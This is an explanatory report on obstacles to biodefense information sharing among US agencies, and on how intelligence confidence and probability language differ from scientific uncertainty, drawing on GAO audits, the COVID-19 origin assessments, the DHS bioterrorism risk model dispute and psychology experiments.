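None of the obstacles so far involves need-to-know. A need-to-know problem arises if an intelligence agency has a Secret report that a hostile group was interested in this disease. The analyst with the report may never hear about the pigs. If he does, he can't just call the veterinarian in charge and share it. The veterinarian would need a clearance, work that requires the report, and a secure place to read it, and the agency that wrote the report may also have to consent. Without the report, the veterinarian has no particular reason to ask whether someone infected the pigs deliberately. A short unclassified warning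 to look for signs of deliberate infection might be enough, but someone with access to the report would have to write it.

Any conclusion then has to get back to the state. NBIC emails a daily summary, but most readers have to log in to a Homeland Security network for its longer reports. Officials at five federal agencies and both health associations described trouble with access. Between 2019 and 2022, federal, state and local recipients opened an average of only 16 to 21 per cent of NBIC's emails each year, although many could read the main points in a preview.

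### No common view of the threat

GAO's 2017 audit looked at more than who had which data. It found extensive contact between agencies. CDC officials alone belonged to about 10 to 20 working groups, and three departments had laboratories on the same campus at Fort Detrick. But no one was required to compare all the biological threats to the country and decide which should get the most money.

The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment covered terrorist attacks on people but left out natural outbreaks and attacks by foreign governments. Because its mission was different, the Defense Department used the assessment only indirectly and relied partly on a threat assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency. A group led by the health department decided which vaccines and drugs to stockpile, and it might not consider a threat to crops or livestock unless the threat also endangered human health.

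The main problem is that the agencies have separate missions and budgets. Giving everyone access to every document would not solve this, because the Defense Department had the risk assessment and still had little use for it. In 2015, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, similarly blamed weak collaboration on a lack of strategic leadership. The 2018 national strategy was supposed to help, but GAO found in 2020 that the agencies had not settled how they would make decisions together. In another audit, according to HSToday, GAO found that the Defense Department did not fully know even its own biodefense capabilities or where they fell short.

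### Whether sharing has improved

Officials spoke more favorably of NBIC in 2023. Staff at 11 of the 12 agencies GAO interviewed routinely used NBIC's reports, and several said the reports had been particularly helpful early in the COVID-19 pandemic. NBIC had begun covering the disease in early January 2020. It had also gained access to wildlife, flight and cargo data.

Some of the apparent improvement may be due to who answered. GAO had chosen agencies that knew NBIC's work or took part in its activities, while CDC, the most important source of health data, did not routinely read NBIC's reports. In NBIC's own survey that year, 72 per cent of respondents agreed that its reports contained information they weren't seeing elsewhere. But only 148 of 1,522 recipients replied, and just over half of those worked for Homeland Security.

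Auditors can count liaisons, data agreements and unopened emails, but they cannot count the outbreaks that someone would have caught sooner with better sharing. If an agency keeps back a report, the people who might have understood it usually don't know it exists, and the agency may never learn it was important. Unlike the Curveball inquiry, a routine audit has no known mistake to work back from. GAO also depends on officials to explain their own conduct, and it is easier for them to cite the law than to admit they don't trust another agency. The audits may therefore overstate the legal barriers and understate officials' reluctance to share.

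### The intelligence centre and the outlook in 2026

ODNI founded the National Counterproliferation Center in 2005, partly on the advice of the Silberman-Robb commission, to coordinate the intelligence agencies' efforts to counter weapons of mass destruction. It became the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced plans to break up the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center. In ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, her office called the centre redundant because the National Intelligence Council already monitored intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The office also said global health fell "well outside" its core mission, and expected to save about $29 million a year. Gabbard planned to move the centre's functions to the council and to ODNI's Mission Integration directorate,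 according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*.

That June, some senators had instead proposed a bill to move the centre to the CIA and drop "biosecurity" from its name, according to ClearanceJobs' *What the 2025 ODNI Reform Act Means for the Intelligence Community* (2025). The intelligence law of December 2025 also has a section on the centre. Congress was still reshaping Gabbard's office in May 2026, when the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill to repeal various positions, centres and offices there, according to the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

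It is unclear how much the break-up will harm biodefense. Having fewer offices could reduce delays in sharing reports, and the change may not cut a link between NBIC and ODNI, which had no direct relationship in 2015. But Gabbard's argument about redundancy concerned monitoring foreign weapons. An intelligence office that sees global health as another agency's job is unlikely to set up the organised channel to health agencies that the NIH official found missing. The White House could set one up, though health and homeland security officials told GAO in 2017 that biodefense groups there might not survive a change of president.

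Two recent reports suggest that the link between health and intelligence agencies will matter more. In one, *Deterrence by Resilience*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) warn that biological capabilities once limited to government programmes are increasingly available to others. They treat the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in disease monitoring. They also want the government to get better at attribution, or working out who was behind an attack, because they think this would deter attackers. Spies are less likely to notice a small group than a large government programme, so the first sign of an attack may be a laboratory result like the one from the pig farms. Finding the culprit could then require both the laboratory's samples and the intelligence agencies' secret reports.

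The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI developers need biological threat information from the government to build meaningful safeguards, and that agencies need access to the developers' advanced models. If the most useful threat information is classified, a developer's staff will face the same barriers as the veterinarian.

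## How intelligence judgments on biological threats differ from scientific papers

A biologist with access to a secret assessment still has to judge how much of it to believe. Intelligence analysts and scientists both weigh evidence and say how sure they are, but they mean different things by "confidence", and their readers differ greatly in how much of the work they can check.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203, sets the main rules for American analysts. Congress demanded clearer statements of uncertainty in 2004, after the September 2001 attacks and the failed estimate on Iraq. ODNI issued the first version in 2007. The table compares an assessment that follows these rules with a typical biology paper.

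| Part | Intelligence assessment | Scientific paper |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Often comes from a decision maker, with a deadline | Researchers pick one they think they can answer |
| Evidence | Everything available, including secret reports that many readers can't see | Data and published work that the authors cite and often share |
| Method | Comparison of rival explanations, largely by judgment | A procedure that others should be able to repeat |
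| Uncertainty | A probability word and, separately, a level of confidence | Usually a statistical interval or test |
| Dissent | Agencies that disagree can state their own positions | Authors agree on one text, and critics publish elsewhere |
| Review | Colleagues, managers and sometimes chosen outsiders | Usually a few outside specialists whom an editor picks |
| Correction | A later assessment should explain any change | Public corrections, retractions and failed repeats |

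Scientific papers differ from secret intelligence assessments less in peer review than in how many people can check them afterward. Journal referees rarely repeat an experiment, and they miss many errors. Much of the checking in science happens after publication, when anyone who doubts a result can look at the methods and data and try again, but few people can do this with a secret assessment.

In some ways the directive requires more than journals do. Analysts must consider plausible alternative explanations. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must say so and explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they should name developments that would change their judgment. An analyst who thinks managers have distorted a judgment for political reasons can complain to an independent ombuds at ODNI, normally after trying their own agency's procedures.

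### Likelihood and confidence

The directive requires analysts who express a probability in words to use one of two sets of terms, in which each term corresponds to a range of percentages.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
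| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale leaves out 0 and 100 per cent, so analysts can't use it to claim certainty. Some of the ranges are so wide that "likely" covers both a 56 per cent and a 79 per cent chance, which a policymaker might well treat differently. Agencies have tried using numbers directly. A CIA history describes a 1976 experiment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages in two of its main product lines.

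*Confidence* describes how good the basis for a judgment is, separately from how probable the judgment is. It can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and how well analysts understand the subject. Suppose analysts conclude in two reports that a country has "likely" restarted a weapons programme. One report relies on a single defector whom nobody can question, and the other on satellite images and several independent informants. The probability is the same, but the first report deserves much lower confidence because one new piece of information could easily overturn it. An agency can also have high confidence that the odds are roughly even.

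The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. It does not define low, moderate or high confidence. The National Intelligence University, a government college for intelligence staff, found that agencies used the levels inconsistently as a result. One agency may therefore assign moderate confidence to a judgment that another would give low confidence.

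A scientist's *confidence interval* differs from an intelligence analyst's confidence level. A vaccine trial might find that a vaccine cuts infections by 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 45 to 72. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true figure, provided their assumptions held. Anyone with the data can recalculate the interval, but it mostly covers chance variation, and a reader could not tell from it that somebody had faked the records. An analyst is supposed to account for lying sources and mistaken assumptions when choosing a confidence level, but nobody can recalculate that level.

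### The origin of COVID-19

In 2021 President Joe Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to review how the COVID-19 pandemic began. ODNI (2021) published their main conclusions on 27 August and a fuller declassified version, *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, on 29 October. The agencies agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon, and thought that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak. They disagreed about whether people first caught it naturally from an animal or through a laboratory-associated incident, but all considered both explanations plausible.

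In March 2023 Congress passed a law ordering ODNI to declassify its information on possible links between the pandemic and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. ODNI's report that June named several agencies. The Energy Department had moved from undecided to favouring a laboratory incident, with low confidence, according to press reports. The CIA made the same shift in January 2025.

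| Body | 2021 | 2023 | Known change since |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments | Natural, low confidence | Natural | None |
| Four unnamed agencies | Natural, low confidence | Natural | None |
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory, moderate confidence | None |
| Energy Department | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence | None |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence |
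| One unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | None |

The five bodies that favored a natural origin and the three that favored a laboratory origin read many of the same reports and scientific papers rather than running independent studies, so their positions should not be counted as votes. The 2021 assessment attributes their disagreement largely to how they weighed this material and the gaps in it.

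The method was closer to a structured argument than to an experiment. At a two-day meeting in June 2021, analysts from across the agencies checked whether each report was consistent with each of the two explanations. Most reports were consistent with both, and the analysts judged the rest unreliable. In a later exercise, teams debated the two explanations to strengthen the case for each.

Analysts who favoured a natural origin pointed to earlier outbreaks that started in animals, the many people in China who handle wildlife, and the officials' apparent ignorance of the virus. Those who favoured a laboratory incident stressed that the Wuhan researchers had worked with related viruses, sometimes with what the analysts considered inadequate precautions. They also noted that the first known clusters were all in Wuhan. Much of this evidence came from published research, but the declassified text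 usually cites only "academic literature", whereas a biology journal would require the specific papers to be named.

The Intelligence Community said what evidence would help settle the origin of COVID-19. Analysts wanted either evidence of the specific route by which the virus passed from an animal to people, or evidence that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus or a very close relative before the outbreak. They also published a list of questions for China. Many scientific papers are less clear about what evidence would change their conclusions.

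The agencies did not follow all their own rules. Most of them judged "with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered", which puts a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. They also called one origin or the other "most likely", a phrase not on Directive 203's scale. If there are only two explanations, "most likely" could mean anything from just over 50 per cent to near certainty.

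### How people read "low confidence"

On 25 January 2025, the CIA announced its new position, held with "low confidence", that a "research-related origin" of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one, though both remained plausible. According to CBS News, the change was not due to new intelligence. KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* reported that William Burns, the outgoing director, had asked the agency's analysts and scientists for a clear determination.

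The question may therefore have changed more than the evidence did. An analyst whose honest answer is "we can't tell" may still lean one way if the director insists on a choice, so "undecided" and "laboratory, low confidence" could describe nearly the same view.

Fortune (2025) explained "low confidence" well, telling readers that it suggested the evidence was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". The Daily Mail wrote in a headline that the CIA now believed the virus "DID come from Chinese lab", which fact-checkers at Science Feedback rated a misrepresentation. The Washington Times (2025) reported that CIA analysts thought the virus had more than likely begun at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, though the CIA statement it quoted did not name a laboratory.

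A virologist would probably treat a "low confidence" judgment as a hypothesis and collect more data. According to the Wikipedia article *Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, the World Health Organization acknowledged the intelligence agencies' views but said they had not shared their information with it or presented anything conclusive. Scientists can challenge a published argument in more detail. In a 2022 *Science* paper, for example, Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of early patients and argued that the pandemic had started at Wuhan's Huanan market. Other researchers then used the same data to dispute the paper's statistics.

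A reader without access to secret evidence can still learn from the CIA's statement that the agency leans towards a research-related origin, thinks its grounds are weak, and could change its mind. The reader can't tell how far above 50 per cent the agency's estimate is, or whether the CIA has secret evidence that virologists lack. "Research-related" also doesn't mean that anyone engineered the virus. In the 2021 assessment, a researcher catching a natural virus while collecting animal samples counted as a laboratory-associated incident.

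### Disagreements that stayed inside

The agencies' published split shows more disagreement than most scientific papers do, but it can hide arguments within each agency. In May 2026 James Erdman, a CIA operations officer who had worked on an ODNI investigation of the pandemic's origins, testified to a Senate committee that CIA analysts had repeatedly favoured a laboratory origin between 2021 and 2023, and that managers had altered or buried their findings. The Washington Times (2026) reported his account that on 12 August 2021 the CIA was considering saying publicly that it favoured a laboratory origin, but had changed course five days later. He also said the CIA had withheld records from ODNI's investigators, according to Reason.

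A CIA spokesperson called Erdman's testimony "dishonest political theater", and Erdman acknowledged that he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. Managers are supposed to challenge analysts' drafts, and outsiders would need to read the successive versions to tell whether these managers improved a weak argument or suppressed a good one. Journals often keep referees' reports private too, but a scientist can submit a rejected paper to another journal.

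In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, released nearly 400 pages of records. U.S. Right to Know, a nonprofit newsroom that has sued for such records, describes them in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*. The records included a May 2020 study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose analysts gave "equal weight" to natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the escape of a modified one. Intelligence agencies had left this study out of their public assessments. In a March 2020 email, an analyst urged colleagues to set "a very high threshold" before concluding that researchers had enhanced the virus.

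These records suggest that analysts were seriously weighing several explanations. ODNI described the records much more firmly. It titled its page *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, referring to Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute. In *Press Releases 2026* (2026), ODNI said the Wuhan work was now "widely viewed" as the source of an accidental leak, but gave no probability or confidence level for that claim. A press release may not count as an analytic product under the directive, but ordinary readers are unlikely to know the difference.

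Carlson (2026) reported in *Animal spillover?* for NPR that the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument in July 2026. In November, Erdman, by then retired, disputed ODNI's claim that it could not release more records. He said the intelligence reports he had seen were still readable after officials removed the sensitive parts, according to Kamb (2026) in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*.

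### Judging before the evidence is in

Scientists can leave a question open until better data arrive, but a president deciding how hard to press China over laboratory safety can't always wait, and a firm answer in ten years may be useless. ODNI's directive requires analysts to deliver their work in time for officials to act on it, and not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A low-confidence judgment can therefore be proper intelligence work even though it would make a poor scientific paper.

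Analysts also have to consider that someone may be deceiving them. Biologists sometimes encounter fraud, but the viruses they study can't deliberately mislead them. In the COVID-19 case, China limited international investigators' access to sites and promoted a theory about imported frozen food that American analysts considered extremely unlikely. The Wuhan institute did not fully disclose until 2021 that it had collected eight other coronaviruses from a mine in 2015. Such gaps might indicate a cover-up, embarrassment or an ordinary delay in publishing.

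Intelligence agencies can sometimes answer questions that virologists can't, such as what Chinese officials knew and when. Agencies often can't publish the evidence for those answers without exposing a source, but it is harder to see why they could not name the journal articles they relied on.

### A model of bioterrorism

Some assessments look much more like science because they use numbers throughout. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefense spending. The research contractor Battelle produced the first *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* for DHS in 2006. It ranked 28 disease agents by risk and was originally classified Secret.

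*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the department's model as an *event tree*, a branching diagram of the steps from a terrorist group's decision to attack to the consequences. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each branch, such as the choice of a target or success in acquiring an agent. The model multiplied the probabilities along each path, and other models estimated how many people would fall ill or die.

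Suppose, with invented figures, that the experts give a group a 10 per cent chance of choosing a particular agent, a 20 per cent chance of then acquiring it and a 50 per cent chance of then using it successfully. The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people on average, this path adds 10 expected deaths to the agent's total.

The department then *normalised* the results, dividing each agent's risk by the total for all agents. Two agents with 10 and 30 expected deaths would score 25 and 75 out of 100, and so would two agents with 1,000 and 3,000. The scores show which agent is worse but not whether either is bad enough to justify a new vaccine.

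### What the reviewers objected to

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. In an interim report in early 2007, the council's committee called it "adequate but incomplete". In its far harsher final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the committee found mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, and advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had fixed it.

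The committee's main objection was that terrorists can change their plans in response to defenses. Experts can estimate the probability of an earthquake because building codes don't affect where it strikes, but a terrorist group might see that the government had stockpiled a vaccine and switch to another agent. The committee wanted the probability of each choice to be calculated from a model of what terrorists were trying to achieve, rather than entered as an expert's estimate.

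DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and abilities when they gave their estimates. It also thought the committee's alternative, a model in which terrorists always pick the deadliest option, assumed too much. Terrorists would have to know which option that was, and the US government's own models couldn't always predict it.

Both sides had a point. Real terrorists are often ill-informed, and their past behaviour is evidence. But the assessment was supposed to help officials choose defences, and estimates made beforehand can't show how attackers would respond to the defences chosen. *Scientists Urge DHS*, by five members of the committee, also argues, less convincingly, that multiplying many small probabilities would have made the September 2001 attacks look insignificant. Any one detailed plot is unlikely, but an event tree adds up many plots,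 so a low probability for one path doesn't by itself make the total low.

The committee also thought the disease models needed more detail than the available data could support, which gave "an illusion" of precision. DHS answered that the committee had relied on a briefing about plans for 2008 and criticised the wrong model. The type it criticised covered only 6 of the 28 agents in 2006.

Another dispute involved something close to the difference between likelihood and confidence. DHS had asked its experts for a range of possible probabilities at each step, with some values more plausible than others. The committee thought a single average at each step would be enough, because the final average would be the same. DHS replied that without the ranges, officials would mistake an uncertain ranking of agents for a firm one. The committee's approach simplifies the arithmetic, but DHS had the better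 case about what decision makers need to see.

### Reviewing a secret model

The Academies sent the committee's report to peer reviewers, as usual, but the reviewers couldn't read the Secret assessment. They could judge only the committee's description of it, which DHS considered inaccurate. Secrecy therefore weakened the peer review, which might otherwise have helped DHS's case.

Access was also a problem within the committee. Its members explained their change of mind partly by saying that they had received the full 2006 assessment only after finishing the interim report. DHS said its security records showed that it had sent copies to the chairman, Gregory Parnell, and another member in October 2006, months before the interim report came out. Both accounts could be true if most members received the assessment later.

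DHS also had to check the draft report for secrets before the Academies could publish it, and its staff used that check to write a long technical rebuttal. Authors don't normally see a bad review of their work first and decide which parts must stay secret. However, nothing in the exchange shows that DHS used secrecy as a pretext to remove criticism.

The argument over mathematical errors is the hardest for outsiders to judge. DHS could identify only three possible errors and accepted one, in an equation for the number of attacks a group might carry out before being stopped. It said this error did not affect the published rankings because normalisation cancelled it out. That seems plausible, since a factor that scales every agent's risk equally disappears when you divide by the total. For the other two, DHS cited appendices that most readers could not see.

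### What the department changed

DHS corrected the equation for its 2008 edition and added economic, environmental and agricultural losses, as the committee had asked. It planned to keep working on models of terrorists' decisions from the 2009 budget year. It kept relative scores but calculated them with an improved formula that a committee member had helped develop. White House and department officials had said they wanted relative risk, and James Petro told the committee that the rankings were useful to him at the White House. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in the 2008 edition would alter the committee's assessment of the method.

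In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (October 2008), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. It posted this statement with the Council committee's report, its own rebuttal and 287 pages of supporting material, including emails with committee members. Few intelligence disputes leave such a full public record, but outsiders still could not compare either side's claims with DHS's complete 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment.

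## Experiments on secrecy, probability words and information sharing

DHS argued that officials would misread its rankings if they couldn't see the ranges behind them. Psychologists test such claims about readers by giving similar people different versions of the same document. They have used this method to study whether labeling information secret makes it seem better, and what numbers people have in mind when they read "likely". In related experiments, researchers give the members of a group different facts and observe whether they put them together.

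No experiment appears to have tested biodefense professionals on any of these questions, and few have tested practising intelligence analysts. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* noted in 2015 that few behavioural studies had examined how well analysts make judgments, and most of the later samples are small. The test materials mostly concern foreign policy, climate or invented choices, so applying the results to someone reading a Secret report on a foreign laboratory takes some guesswork.

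### The secret label

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, reported three experiments on American foreign policy. The secrecy heuristic is the rule of thumb that secret information is good information. In the first experiment, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information. In the second, people judged State Department and National Security Council documents to be of higher quality if they believed the documents were secret. The third repeated that result with a Council document, and also found that people thought better of others' decisions when those decisions rested on secret information.

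The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described one experiment in which participants read two papers from 1995 on whether the United States should try to stop Belarus selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper was in favour and the Council's was against. The researchers told some participants that the State Department's paper had been classified, and told others that the Council's had. On average, participants rated information significantly higher when they thought it was secret. The papers' content can't explain this difference, because each paper appeared under both labels.

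"Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation. It isn't a measure of how often a label would change an actual decision. The experiments also don't show that trusting secret documents more is always a mistake. Van Boven and Judd wrote in The New York Times that people inflate the value of secret information simply because it is secret, which fits their results. But the label would be a fair clue to quality if agencies classified only valuable, hard-to-get information. In practice, the label is a weak clue because agencies overclassify and sometimes choose a level for convenience.

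Later work suggests the effect extends to people trained in intelligence, who are much more like biodefense staff than members of the public are. *Seduced by Secrecy* (Pedersen and Jansen, 2019) compared secret and open sources in an experiment on such people. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examined how the public reacts when unnamed officials reveal a little of a secret policy. In two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, such remarks could raise support for using military force because people inferred that the policy was working.

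Cleared biologists might be less impressed by the label, since they see every day how routinely people apply it, but experience may not always remove the bias. In *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, published in the CIA's own journal, Mercado (2005) complained that too many policymakers and intelligence officers assume covertly acquired information is better, though this is one insider's impression. The bias would be especially harmful in biology because so much of the best evidence is public. In the yellow rain dispute, for example, pollen specialists and a bee expert did more to resolve the question than the secret reports did.

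### What readers think "likely" means

*Making better decisions in groups* recounts how Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's office for national estimates, learned that his colleagues took "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. Official scales such as the one in Directive 203 are supposed to prevent such disagreement. Committees based most of these scales on what they thought the words should mean, and psychologists tested them only later.

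*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites an older synthesis of 20 studies, which found that different populations gave broadly similar average readings for most of 52 probability expressions, with the notable exception of "possible". Officials who read the same report may still interpret it differently, because individuals vary a great deal around the average.

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) asked 34 Canadian analysts how well each probability from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten, could stand in for phrases such as "very likely". They used the answers to build a new scale that assigned each probability to the phrase it fitted best. They then checked the scale against 27 British analysts' readings of the phrases. It matched 79 per cent of those readings, compared with 56 per cent for the British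 official scale of the time and 53 per cent for the American one. For most phrases, the British analysts' readings were closer to the American scale than to the British one.

The 79 per cent partly reflects wider categories at the ends of the scale. The Canadians' best match for "remote chance" averaged 23 per cent, while on the American scale the term means 1 to 5 per cent. A scale based on how such readers interpret the terms will be easier to understand, but it leaves no word for a very small probability. Biodefense assessments need such a word, because a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack may justify very different spending from a 20 per cent chance.

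A more recent study, *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025), found the same problem. Sixty-two Dutch analysts and officer cadets saw a chart that linked 12 people to an insurgent group, with a probability phrase on each link, and estimated how likely each person was to belong to the group. Their estimates for "remote chance" ranged from 5 to 65 per cent. The median was 30 per cent, the same as for "unlikely" and three times the median for "highly unlikely". Estimates for "likely" and "highly likely" were close to the official British values. "Remote chance" may be harder for people whose first language isn't English, but NATO allies share reports in English, so the confusion would matter in practice. The study also tested darker or thicker lines in place of the words, and neither worked better overall.

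### Printing the percentages

One easy remedy is to print the official numerical range next to the probability word. David Budescu and colleagues tested this on sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has its own scale. In one of their studies, readers' best guesses fell within the official range 21 per cent of the time with words alone, 19 per cent with a separate table of meanings and 30 per cent with the numbers in the sentence. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues cite these figures in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) and ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence community's scale.

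Wintle and colleagues showed 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian, eight sentences from published US intelligence reports. They randomly assigned each person to one of four formats and asked for lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. The main score measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought this score was too harsh. The official range for "likely" is 55 to 80 per cent. A reader who took it to mean 60 to 75 per cent had understood it correctly, but scored only 60 out of 100 because the narrower range covered 15 of the official range's 25 percentage points. Mandel and Irwin rescored the data so that any range inside the official one got full marks.

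| Format | Overlap, original scoring | Overlap, rescored | Best guess in official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to a table of meanings | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the cursor is over the word | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Percentages in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The scores depend heavily on the scoring method, but people shown the numerical range in brackets did best under every method. The table of meanings did little, partly because only 47 per cent of the people given the link opened it. To some extent the brackets condition only tests whether people can copy a number they have been shown, but 18 per cent of best guesses still fell outside a range printed in the same sentence.

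The result also holds on other scales. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested NATO's scale with 1,202 people and found that numbers, alone or beside the words, produced better agreement than words alone. For an example closer to biology, *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of medicine leaflets, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those told that a side effect was "rare" put the chance at 18 per cent on average, against 2.1 per cent for those given the numerical equivalent. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* draws on Budescu's work and notes that researchers consistently criticise using the words alone.

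Analysts have resisted stating probabilities as numbers because they worry that a percentage looks like a measurement when it is a judgment. Wintle and colleagues recount a trial in which a Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Staff disliked the idea at first but got used to it, and using numbers made them pay more attention to what they were claiming. It is less clear whether numbers also make a forecaster more believable. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, reproduced an earlier finding that they do, but only for low-probability forecasts that turned out wrong. Words did better when such forecasts turned out right.

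Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that people also use vague language strategically when they have an incentive to persuade. In one of their two experiments, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. Numbers are also preserved better than words when messages are retold, according to Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021), who used messages from official documents, some of them on public health. This matters for any report that passes through several people, as the doubts about Curveball did on their way up the CIA.

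Agencies may soon use AI language models to summarise their assessments. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compares the models' probability words with figures from human studies and finds that they diverge. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites earlier work in which models converted such words into numbers much as people do, except that the models' prior beliefs about a statement distorted the number. An agency that uses a model this way should probably make sure the summaries keep the percentages.

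### What percentages don't fix

Brackets can't help with confidence, which is a separate idea from probability. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. The confidence term affected where people placed their estimate more than how wide they made the range, although low confidence should widen the range and leave its centre roughly unchanged. Both analysts and lay people confused confidence with probability. About a quarter of the analysts also gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when asked for their best estimate and its limits at slightly different times. This is the best evidence that officials might misread a judgment like the CIA's "low confidence" statement on COVID-19, though 41 analysts is a small sample.

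Even a probability that readers understand correctly can be wrong. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, by far the largest sample of security professionals in this research. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs was true. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true about 57 per cent of the time. The officials were just as overconfident when they answered in words instead of numbers.

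Friedman measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who didn't. The training helped, but the trained officials' average was still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time.

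These were quick answers to survey questions, often outside the officials' fields, so considered analysis may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which were somewhat underconfident. Nobody has published a comparable record for biological threats, and one would be hard to compile because attacks are rare and many of the judgments are secret.

Probability words are also a problem when they describe rare events. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less when it described triggering an avalanche. Some of them may have considered even a 10 per cent chance high, given the harm an avalanche can do. People who assess biological attacks could easily do the same, and a reader in another department would have no way of noticing.

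### Groups whose members hold different facts

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the *hidden profile*, an experiment in which a group's members together have enough information to choose the best option, but no single member does. Suppose three officials must choose between two vaccine suppliers. Supplier A has six points in its favour and three against, while supplier B has three in its favour and six against. If all the points matter equally, A is better.

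The experimenter tells all three officials the three points against A and the three points for B. The experimenter then splits up the other points, giving each official two points for A and two points against B that no one else gets.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| What each official knows | 2 for, 3 against | 3 for, 2 against |
| What the three know together | 6 for, 3 against | 3 for, 6 against |

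Each official starts out preferring B, so they would vote unanimously for the worse supplier. The group can identify the better supplier only if its members tell each other what each alone knows. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* uses the same numbers for a choice between two job applicants.

Group members often don't share facts that only they know. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of groups with a hidden profile, meaning that the facts needed to identify the best decision were split among members. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that these groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Hidden-profile groups spent much more of their discussion on what everyone already knew. Larger groups talked for longer, but spent a greater share of that time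 on shared facts.

This failure happens partly because any of the three officials can bring up a point that all of them know, but only one can bring up a point that the others lack. People also repeat shared points, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes much of the failure to people not allowing for that repetition. Similarly, a reader can count the same secret source more than once when several agencies cite it.

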